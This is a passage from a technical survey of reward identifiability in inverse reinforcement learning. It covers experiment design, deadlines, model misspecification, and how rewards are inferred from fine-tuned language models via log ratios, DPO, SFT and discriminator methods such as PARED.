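An experimenter who can design the environments needs surprisingly few to identify the reward. Amin and Singh study an agent that is exactly optimal and whose reward depends only on the state. They scale the reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, then find it in two stages.

In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where she is or move to the paired state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If she is indifferent at α = 0.4, the state is worth 0.6 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is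 1. The experimenter finds the indifference point by repeatedly halving the range of α, and can do so for all states at once.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.001, about 24 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and ten for the gambles. The experiments also recover the strength of an optimal agent's preferences, although they can't rule out a constant reward.

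Amin and Singh acknowledge that real experimenters can't freely choose which states an agent moves to and with what probability. When only a limited set of environments is available, they suggest always picking the one that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of the feasible set. If the best strategy guarantees a certain reduction in n experiments, this greedy method guarantees a reduction within ε of that in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper limit on the initial volume.

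Their test uses 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter can only place walls. One cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. A path to the best cell may pass through one of the lesser ones only because it is on the way, and adding a wall shows whether the agent would detour to reach it. With a single maze, the margin rule misjudged the reward of at least one cell by more than 5 on average, even when that maze was the best of 100 and the sparsity penalty had its best setting.

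### What a deadline reveals

A known deadline can replace a second environment. If the task never ends, shaping the reward with a function Φ changes every policy's total discounted reward by −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. If the task ends after T steps and nothing afterwards matters, the change also includes γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on where the agent finishes.

For the commuter, the last step before a deadline is like the strike, because where she ends up no longer matters. If she is at home, she is indifferent between going and staying under her true reward, but under the shaped reward from the first section, going earns 9 and she would almost certainly go.

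Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine when a deadline is enough to identify the reward. They assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, that her actions have deterministic outcomes and that her reward doesn't change over time. A trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer can learn the difference in total reward between any two trajectories with the same start. Whether he can also work out the individual rewards depends on how varied the trajectories are.

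For example, suppose that a building has red and blue rooms and that every move leads to a room of the other colour. Adding 1 to every reward in the red rooms adds the same amount to the total reward of all trajectories with the same start and length, so the change is undetectable. If even one room lets the agent stay in place, some of these trajectories spend more time in red rooms than others, and the change becomes detectable.

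Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove that this kind of cycle is the only obstacle in environments where every combination of state and action can eventually follow every other. If the deadline is distant enough, the reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop through the environment. A fast algorithm can check this condition. For neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values, they recommend building a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

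The result can fail when actions have random outcomes. If every action is equally likely to lead to any state, a soft-optimal agent chooses at random even if one state is worth 10 more than the others. Cao and colleagues extend the theorem to environments with chance events, but they assume that the agent can reach every state and that her actions have sufficiently varied effects. The observer must also know when the demonstrator thinks the task ends and what she expects to receive then. Experimenters can set a deadline in a laboratory, but records of everyday behaviour rarely include one.

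### Assuming more about the reward

If the reward depends only on the state, one soft-optimal demonstrator may be enough. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions. They also show that there may be no state-only reward that explains the behavior, so an observer can test the assumption. The assumption fails for the commuter. If going and staying had the same reward in each state, 0.686 − 0.9D and 1.686 − 0.9D would both have to be zero, which is impossible for any single value of D.

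When a suitable reward exists, it is unique up to a constant if different actions lead to sufficiently different places. The same condition makes two discount factors sufficient in one environment.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies demonstrators whose rewards can change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because c can take new values at every step. The paper reduces the ambiguity by assuming either that the reward changes as few times as possible or that it combines a small number of unknown features.

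Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then beginning a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of reward changes. It doesn't always give a unique reward, because several constant rewards may explain the same period and the algorithm picks any of them.

The method also needs a lot of data. On a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps, it found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

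Shehab and colleagues apply the assumption of few features by arranging the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and looking for a low-rank solution. They replace the rank with the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is easier to minimise. They simulated an agent whose interest in a home cell and a water cell varied over time, then tested whether the inferred reward could predict its movements after they added walls. The average log-likelihood was −1.252 for the inferred reward, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a maximum-entropy reward that couldn't change over time. However, the true reward did consist of two features, so the test shows only how useful the assumption is when it holds.

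### Demonstrators who do worse

Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one reduces a different part of the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* splits a feasible reward into state values V and advantages, as the centroid rule does. Let ζ(s,a) be the negative of the advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the optimal expert's choice. If a weaker expert's value is known to be within ξ of the best from every state, then

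Σ over (s,a) of (expected discounted number of times she takes a in s) × ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ

from every starting state.

For example, suppose the optimal expert always takes a1 and the weaker one takes a2 half the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the weaker expert takes a2 a discounted total of five times. If her bound is 1, a2 is at most 0.2 worse than a1. Her behaviour gives no information about a3, because she never takes it.

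The constraint doesn't involve V, so weaker experts can show that a mistake isn't very harmful, but not whether the demonstrators value an action for its own sake or for where it leads. Since the constraint only limits ζ from above, it also never excludes a constant reward. The feasible sets that Kim and colleagues build from suboptimal demonstrators alone share these weaknesses.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

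All these results rely on a model of how the agent chooses. The observer can learn the commuter's rewards from the strike only by converting her choice probabilities into differences in value, and the conversion would be different for another kind of agent. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model still let an observer infer a usable reward.

Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. Door A earns 0.5 and ends the task. Door B earns nothing and leads to a room with three options, each of which earns nothing and ends the task. Door A is better. But a soft-optimal agent gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied, so at temperature 1 the room is worth log 3, or about 1.10, to her. After discounting by 0.9, door B is worth 0.99, and she chooses it 62% of the time. An analyst who thinks she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that door B is better, and a planner that uses the reward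 he infers will always choose it.

Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality is certain to find the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state. The exact probabilities don't matter, as long as all are positive. Ranking all policies correctly is harder. The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models guarantee it even if the analyst has the wrong temperature, but not if he makes any other error. The assumption of exact optimality tolerates no misspecification.

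Small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can also lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose someone can pay 44 for a licence that earns 5 at every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the income is worth 45, so buying is worth 1 more than not buying. An analyst who knows the income but not the price can infer this difference of 1 from how often she buys. But if he believes her discount factor is 0.91, he values the income at about 50.6 and infers a price of about 49.6. A planner that uses this price with the correct discount factor will not buy, because it values the income at only 45.

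These are worst-case results, and the error is often smaller. If the observer of the strike believed that the commuter's discount factor was 0.95 instead of 0.9, he would estimate the reward for staying at the office as 0.96 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the estimated reward, but better models reduced them.

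### Goals and irrationality

Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can show that a behavioural model is wrong, if no reward fits both sets of observations under that model. This isn't enough to identify the right model when there is no limit on the ways the demonstrator may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward together with a planner, a function that turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward is compatible with any behaviour because the planner may ignore the reward.

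Their most troubling example reverses both the commuter's reward and how she chooses actions. Suppose a perverse commuter has a reward of −1 for staying at the office, and chooses bad actions exactly as often as a sensible person would choose good ones. She behaves just like the original commuter on ordinary days, during the strike, before a deadline and at every discount factor. None of the data in this section can distinguish the two commuters, yet an assistant would have to do the opposite for one of what it does to help the other.

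The perverse explanation is also about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds only a few instructions. One of the simplest explanations combines a planner that considers only the next reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does. This reward is also the centroid for an optimal demonstrator.

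Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is longer, because it must specify a person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they only cover languages in which operations such as reversing a reward are short.

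People agree fairly often about what others want and when others are making a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share some normative assumptions. One such assumption is soft optimality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often. An analyst could also estimate the behavioural model from tasks where she already knows the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the model separately from the reward and met significant practical difficulties.

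### Comparing and combining the approaches

The table covers the selection rules from earlier sections as well as additional data. All of them also need a behavioural model.

| Approach | Information needed | What stays ambiguous | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | The feasible set and a limit on reward size | How actions the demonstrator never takes compare | Exaggerates her preferences |
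| Entropy | Average features or action frequencies, and usually the transition probabilities | Shaping, unless the chosen features exclude it | A reward that fits well but fails in a new environment |
| Prior | Probabilities for all rewards before seeing any behaviour | Whatever the data leave open, where the prior decides | A prior that seems neutral but favours some policies |
| Centroid | Action frequencies | Whether she values an action or where it leads | Repeats her actions when their effects have changed |
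| Worst case | The feasible set and limits on the rewards | The reward itself, since the method only limits the possible loss | Implausible rewards make it too cautious |
| Return gap | Suboptimality bounds and a clearly worse baseline | How to split value between present and future, which the normalisation decides | Rewards mistakes that the baseline doesn't make |
| Normalisation | The reward of one action, or an average reward, in every state | Nothing, if this information is correct | Wrong predictions after the environment changes |
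| Extra data | The same reward under different transitions, discounts or deadlines | A constant, and rewards for things nobody can influence | Similar environments magnify errors |

Extra data combine most easily with other approaches, because they shrink the feasible set and any rule can then choose from what remains. Amin and Singh use the margin rule in this way. For each state, they find the smallest margin by which the observed action beats any alternative in any environment, and they choose the reward that maximises the sum of these margins minus the usual sparsity penalty. Summing a separate margin for every environment would also work, but the optimisation problem would grow faster with each experiment.

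Weaker demonstrators limit how bad the untaken actions can be, and a second environment helps determine the values of states, so the two complement each other. If a researcher can use only one, weaker demonstrators are more useful for judging how bad mistakes are in the original environment, and a second environment is more useful for planning in a new one.

A normalisation and a second environment address the same ambiguity, so an analyst who has both can use one to test the other. Suppose he assumes that staying is worth nothing to the commuter, whether she is at home or at the office. The third equation in her example gives D = −9.24, which makes going to the office worth 9 and leaving it worth −10. This is the shaped reward from the first section, and it fits her ordinary behaviour perfectly. But it predicts that during the strike she will choose "go" at home more than 99.9% of the time,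 when she does so half the time.

The margin, centroid and return-gap rules each pick a single reward, so an analyst can't simply apply all three at once. She can compare the resulting policies, or use the worst-case method to check whether the same policy is best under every remaining candidate reward. If it is, she can choose that policy without choosing a reward.

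## What is left ambiguous when the demonstrator is a language model or its teacher?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each token to the end of the text. An analyst therefore knows exactly which state each action leads to, and only one sequence of actions leads to any given state. This makes inverse reinforcement learning easier to apply to language models than to commuters or worms, but many rewards still fit the same behaviour.

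An analyst may want to know which reward a fine-tuned model acts as if it were maximising. If she has access to the model's probabilities, she can read its policy directly rather than estimate it. She may instead want to infer the reward of the model's teacher, the people or stronger model that wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In that case, she often has only one response to each prompt.

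There are two ways to set up the problem. In the whole-response formulation, the state is the prompt x, and the complete response y is a single action that ends the episode. In the token formulation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so both formulations describe the same model. But a reward in the token formulation also specifies how much each token contributed.

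### The reward behind a fine-tuned model

Developers often fine-tune a base model π_ref by maximising a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all responses. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model departs from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this objective with a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses.

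To find the best policy, let

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

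An observer who sees both models can calculate the first term. She can't calculate Z(x), because it depends on the reward she is trying to find. She can replace the last term with any function f(x) of the prompt, because this multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every response to that prompt, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. The result is the log-ratio formula for a demonstrator whose default policy is the base model. Since no state follows the response, the shaping terms reduce to one unknown number per prompt.

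### Two prompts with two responses each

Suppose that β = 1 and that a model has only two possible responses to a coding question, A and B, and two to a request for a letter, C and D:

| Prompt | Response | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Reward if f = 0 for both prompts | Reward if f = 2 for the coding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 2.59 |
| Coding question | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
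| Letter | C | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Letter | D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both rewards lead to the same fine-tuned model. Under both, A is better than B by 2.20 and D is better than C by 0.98. But with f = 0, D is the best of the four responses and B is the worst. With f = 2 for the coding question, A is the best and B is better than C.

The unknown term is harmless if a developer generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the best, or if she compares two models on the same prompts. The same is true of any comparison of policies from the same starting state. The term matters if she keeps the best tenth of all the responses in a dataset with many prompts, or looks for the prompts that a model answers worst.

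If the analyst infers a separate reward for each turn of a conversation, f can take a different value for every user message. A planner that maximises the sum of these rewards may then steer the user towards messages for which f happens to be high.

### Equivalence classes in direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this ambiguity into a training method. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same function σ as ranking methods such as T-REX. A person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels and the probability becomes

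σ(β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. They also prove that if the base model gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO can therefore represent every class while always picking the same member, the one that satisfies

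Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1 for every prompt x

This normalisation sets a certain average of the base model's rewards to the same level on every prompt, as if the base model handled all prompts equally well. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct answer from 95% to 99%. The answer's log ratio is only 0.04. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a mediocre answer to a hard question from 1% to 30%, the log ratio is 3.4. When responses to different prompts are compared, the log ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed each response's probability, which can be very different from how good the response is.

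Rafailov and colleagues mention other normalisations from earlier work, which set the average reward on each prompt to zero or subtracted the reward of a response written by a person. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, also makes the reward unique. For example, she might assume that "I don't know" has the same reward for every question. No amount of ordinary preference data can test this assumption, because each comparison involves only one prompt. She would need people to compare answers to different prompts.

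### How much credit each token gets

In the token formulation, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the log ratio for each token a is

β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the text before the token, s′ is the text after it, and V is the value of continuing from a given text, including future KL penalties. The V terms are a form of shaping, so when we add up the log ratios along a response, they cancel except at its ends. V is zero at the end because nothing follows. The sum is therefore the total reward minus V(s₀), the value of the prompt, so the total again has one unknown number per prompt.

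The credit for individual tokens is much less certain. Two token rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by shaping. Let Φ(s) be the sum of the differences between the two rewards over all the tokens leading to s. Φ(s) has a single value because only one sequence of tokens leads to s. If the next token leads to s′, its two rewards differ by exactly Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Φ is zero at the start and end of every response. Any way of dividing the totals among the tokens therefore fits the model's behaviour equally well.

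For example, suppose that a maths problem takes two steps, each of which we treat as one token. The answer earns 1 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise. The base model gets each step right half the time, and β is 1. Three ways of assigning credit are:

| | First step right | First step wrong | Second step right after a right first | Second step wrong after a right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
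| Credit at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Log ratio | 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.38 | −0.62 |

In every row, the second step earns no reward if the first is wrong. The first two rows have the same total reward for each answer, and the log ratios add up to 0.36 less, which is the value of the prompt. All three lead to the same fine-tuned model, which gets the first step right 65% of the time and the second step right 73% of the time when the first is right. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour whether the first or second step deserves the credit for a right answer.

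*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for harmless shaping: the potential Φ must be zero at the end, and the shaping must use the same discount factor as the total reward. The first condition is especially important for text because every response ends in a different state, so a potential that varied between final states could add any bonus to any response. The second matters if a developer trains with discounted token rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, an answer with a right first step and a wrong second one gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if credit is given at the start, and nothing if it is given at the end.

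The log ratio has a practical advantage over the other two rows. Its running total partway through a response equals the reward so far plus the value of continuing, minus the value of the prompt, so a program that searches for good responses can use it to judge unfinished ones. But the credit it gives each token depends on the base model's abilities. If the base model always got the second step right after a right first one, the log ratio would give the second step no credit, even though the problem and its reward would be the same.

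A language model's internal scores also leave the reward ambiguous. Before choosing a token, the model computes a score called a logit for each candidate and converts these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues identify this free number with Φ. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, interpret the logits as action values plus an unknown function C of the text so far. To estimate V from the logits, they assume that C usually varies less between texts than V does. The SFT loss doesn't enforce this, because it depends only on the probabilities.

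### When the log ratio is a poor guide

These results assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's probabilities. If the demonstrator is a teacher with one recorded response per prompt, she doesn't. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, give an example with three possible responses that are equally likely under the base model, where the only demonstration is the third response. SFT with no other constraint gives the third response a probability of 1, which makes the log ratio of the other two minus infinity. If the rewards must instead lie between 0 and R, the most likely reward is R for the third response and 0 for the others, and the resulting policy picks the third with probability

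exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β))

This is 58% when R = β and more than 99.9% when R = 10β, so the analyst's choice of bound on the reward determines how strongly the teacher seems to prefer her answer.

Responses that the model almost never produces cause a different problem. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a strange response from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its reward is 6.9β, which may be higher than the reward of any response the model actually gives. Both probabilities are too small to affect behaviour visibly, so the high reward may be an accident of training.

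If the base model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the log ratio is undefined. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy example in which the base model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. People prefer the first response to the second. DPO minimizes its loss by giving the second response a probability of zero, and it can split the rest between the first and third in any way, as long as the first gets some. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty rules out the third response because the penalty for using it is infinite. Language models rarely give a response zero probability, but the example shows that comparing two responses provides little information about a third.

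An unknown β leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, just as an unknown temperature does. A developer who fine-tuned a model with a KL penalty knows β, but a human teacher has no such setting. The wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks responses, but it can change the ranking when the analyst combines that reward with another one. In the coding example, A's reward is higher than B's by 2.2β. Suppose a separate safety score subtracts 1 from A because it is less secure. A still has the higher total if β is 1, but B does if β is 0.1.

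Developers may also want to use the reward with a different base model. Adding a given token to a response still produces the same text, so shaping remains harmless if they optimise the total reward of complete responses. A common shortcut instead multiplies each of the new model's token probabilities by the old ratio π/π_ref, sometimes raised to a power, and rescales them to sum to 1. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that this amounts to guiding the new model with the old model's advantages, which include predictions about how the old model would continue.

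In the maths problem, suppose the new model gets the first step right half the time but the second only 10% of the time. After optimising the total reward, it would get the first step right 54% of the time. The shortcut gives 65%, the same as for the old model, because it overestimates how often a right first step leads to a right answer.

Even an accurately calculated reward can push a new model further than the developer wants. In the coding example, fine-tuning changed the odds of A over B from 1:1 to 9:1. If a new base model already has odds of 9:1, applying the same reward and penalty raises them to 81:1, a probability of 98.8% for A. This is correct if the log ratio represents a real preference that the new model should pursue further, but wrong if the teacher just gives answer A 90% of the time and the developer wants the new model to do the same.

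### What supervised fine-tuning already solves

SFT trains a model to maximise the average log π(y|x) over the teacher's responses. Zeng and colleagues describe an inverse reinforcement learning problem with the same objective and the added constraint that π must be the optimal policy for some reward under a KL penalty. If the reward can be any function, this constraint excludes almost nothing, because any model that gives positive probability to the same responses as the base model is optimal when the reward is its own log ratio to the base model. SFT therefore also solves the inverse problem, and the analyst can calculate a reward from the resulting model without further training.

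Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, reach the same conclusion in the token formulation. They start from IQ-Learn, a method that learns action values Q from demonstrations. With no discounting and no effective penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the average over the teacher's responses of

Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s′)] − V(s₀)

Since V is zero at the end of a response, regrouping the terms gives Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)]. At temperature 1, this equals Σ log π(a|s), which is the SFT objective.

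However, SFT doesn't determine which reference policy belongs in the reward. Wang and colleagues derive SFT from an objective that includes a KL penalty, and point out that the base model's term doesn't depend on π, so it has no effect on the training updates. The reward inferred from the same fine-tuned model therefore depends on which reference the analyst chooses. In the letter example, the reward relative to the base model favours D, because fine-tuning doubled D's probability. Relative to a uniform reference, it favours C, because the fine-tuned model gives C more often. Deciding whether a traveller takes the train from habit or preference is the same problem.

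Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, which measures how strongly a regulariser penalises extreme rewards. They take this as a reason to trust rewards derived from SFT, but the bound doesn't apply there, because their equivalence between SFT and IQ-Learn uses no such regulariser and μ is therefore zero. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the teacher exactly at the solution. With such a regulariser, an exact match would force the reward to be whichever has the smallest penalty, such as zero everywhere, regardless of what the teacher had written.

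### What an explicit reward adds

An explicit reward can change the result if it comes from a limited class of functions, such as the bounded rewards in the example with one demonstration. Li, Li and colleagues learn an explicit reward by alternating between two steps. They raise the reward of the teacher's responses relative to responses sampled from the current model, then fine-tune the model to earn more reward while staying close to the base model. The first step widens the return gap between the teacher and the current model, which serves as the baseline. This baseline improves during training, as in Ng and Russell's comparisons with successive policies.

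SFT uses only the teacher's responses, while this method also lowers the reward of the model's own responses when they differ from hers. It assumes her responses are better, so it may penalise an equally good answer that she did not write.

Zeng and colleagues argue in their survey that an explicit reward should generalise better than imitation. A model that imitates its teacher may make a mistake, reach a text unlike any in the demonstrations and then make further mistakes. A reward that captures the teacher's aims could guide it back. They also describe a recent result that weakens this argument. If training minimises the SFT loss exactly, the guarantees for imitation don't deteriorate as responses get longer. Exact minimisation isn't possible for large neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

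An explicit reward also lets developers combine demonstrations with people's comparisons, because both can train the same reward function. If each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the comparisons still don't determine f(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. A reward network gives a score to every prompt and response, so its scores may seem comparable across prompts even when the data don't support comparing them.

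*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also argues for learning a reward model because a developer can use it to choose among responses after training. It says only reward models make this possible, but a log ratio can also score responses to the same prompt, without a separate reward network. An explicit reward model is worth the extra training only if it judges unfamiliar responses better than the log ratio does.

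## Do rewards learned by contrast with a weaker model work in practice?

Several research groups have trained explicit rewards for language models by contrasting good responses with those of a weaker model. Some only checked whether the reward scored good responses above bad ones. Others used it to pick the best of several responses or to train a model. Training is the most demanding use, because a model that optimises a reward tends to drift towards responses that the reward overrates.

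### Five demonstrators with one tool each

Kim and colleagues tested the return-gap rule on arithmetic questions that take one to five steps. Each step calls one of five tools, for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or raising to a power. Each of the five simulated demonstrators knows only one tool. When a step requires a different one, the demonstrator writes "unknown" instead of the tool's name but still supplies the right numbers. The baseline is the correct response with every tool name replaced by "unknown".

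One experiment used 2,000 questions to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to output advantages. On 200 other questions, the experiment tested whether the model scored the correct response above a copy with one wrong tool name. It did so 70.2% of the time, averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, compared with 32.3% for a maximum-entropy reward. Random scores would give 50%. The trained model's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five.

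The choice of baseline explains why the return gap can favour the right tool even though most demonstrators don't know it. The table shows how often each kind of tool name appears at a typical step. The last two rows replace the baseline with an imaginary base model that picks the right tool half the time:

| | Right tool | "unknown" | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five demonstrators | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
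| Baseline in the experiment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrators minus this baseline | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Imaginary base model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Demonstrators minus the base model | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The baseline in the experiment repeats the demonstrators' own error at every step, so subtracting it removes the error and leaves only what they know. A real base model would almost never write "unknown" as the name of a tool, so the demonstrators would differ from it mainly by writing "unknown", and the return gap would reward them for it. The suboptimality bounds wouldn't prevent this, because a reward that makes "unknown" the best choice also makes the demonstrators look closer to optimal. Kim and colleagues recommend the pretrained model as a natural baseline for fine-tuning, but this experiment doesn't test that advice.

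The scores are also surprisingly low. If the model had ranked the tools it had seen correctly and guessed about the others, it would have scored about 60% with one demonstrator and 100% with five. Its actual score with five was 75.2%. The maximum-entropy result is stranger, because with all five demonstrators the right tool appears in a fifth of the demonstrations at each step and the other real tools never appear. A reward that fits the demonstrations should therefore prefer the right tool. Kim and colleagues attribute the low score to the poor quality of the demonstrations. But poor demonstrators who write "unknown" provide no evidence for a wrong tool that none of them used, so the method may have fitted the data badly.

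They didn't train a model on the inferred advantages, because they thought the extra stage could make the comparison less clear. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can often detect a single wrong word, but not that a model trained on it could learn to use the tools.

### Quality or authorship

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) contrasted a real base model with its fine-tuned version. They had GPT-4 write responses to prompts from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on 25,600 of the harmless responses and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 42,700 of the helpful ones.

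Sun and van der Schaar decided against the obvious way to get a reward from these demonstrations, which is to train a discriminator and reward responses that look like demonstrations. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration rather than the base model's output. They rejected this approach because GPT-4 also differs from a small model in its choice of verbs and its formatting. A discriminator can use these differences to classify responses correctly, and a model trained on the resulting reward would learn to sound like GPT-4 without becoming more helpful. Contrasting the demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's responses could make this worse, because fine-tuning has already narrowed the difference in quality and the remaining differences are more likely to be stylistic.

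They instead trained the discriminator to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from the base model's. Both models come from the same network and share most of their behavior, so their differences are more likely to reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning.

To test the reward, the researchers sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Publicly available reward models rated this method above the two versions that used the demonstrations directly. GPT-4 preferred the chosen response to the fine-tuned model's ordinary one in 68% of the harmlessness cases and preferred the ordinary one in 18%. For helpfulness, the figures were 93% and 3%. Against responses chosen by a reward trained on preference comparisons, the new reward won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 also wrote the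 demonstrations, so it may have favoured its own style.

This reward is closely related to the log ratio from the previous section. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of responses from both models and learns to separate them as well as possible, then

D = π_SFT(y|x) / (π_SFT(y|x) + π_ref(y|x))

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_ref the base model. Sun and van der Schaar use the log odds, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward. Substituting D gives log(π_SFT/π_ref), the log ratio with β = 1, which needs no discriminator. A trained discriminator only approximates it, though the approximation could still be a better guide if it ignores accidental differences between the models. Their comparison of reward models didn't include the log ratio itself, so it can't show whether this happened.

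Like the log ratio, this reward favours more of whatever fine-tuning changed, including any added long-windedness.

### Eight named features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use the demonstrations directly but restrict the discriminator's inputs. Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so a developer can read off what it rewards. It separates the demonstrations from the current model's own responses, and the reward is log D. During training, PARED refits the discriminator to the model's latest responses.

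In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, the method was therefore imitating another AI system and not people. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model that its developers had already taught to follow instructions. A judge model then compared each trained version with this original on 400 prompts for each audience. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained version won, leaving out ties:

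| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations preferred to the model's own responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, and the combination did best. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning, and the combination was still best. Fine-tuning won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED 64.6%, and the two together 65.5%.

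The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are the most useful control because they don't involve contrasting anything with the demonstrations. With the original model as the starting point, they did as well as PARED, so there's no sign that the contrast helped in that case. After fine-tuning, PARED led by 12 percentage points.

PARED's lead didn't carry over to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. There, PARED won 51.7% of comparisons when training started from the original model and 61.8% when it started from the fine-tuned model, while training on the two scores won 68.4% and 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the demonstrator, PARED did better without fine-tuning (71.7%) than after it (66.6%), and fine-tuning alone won 56.1%.

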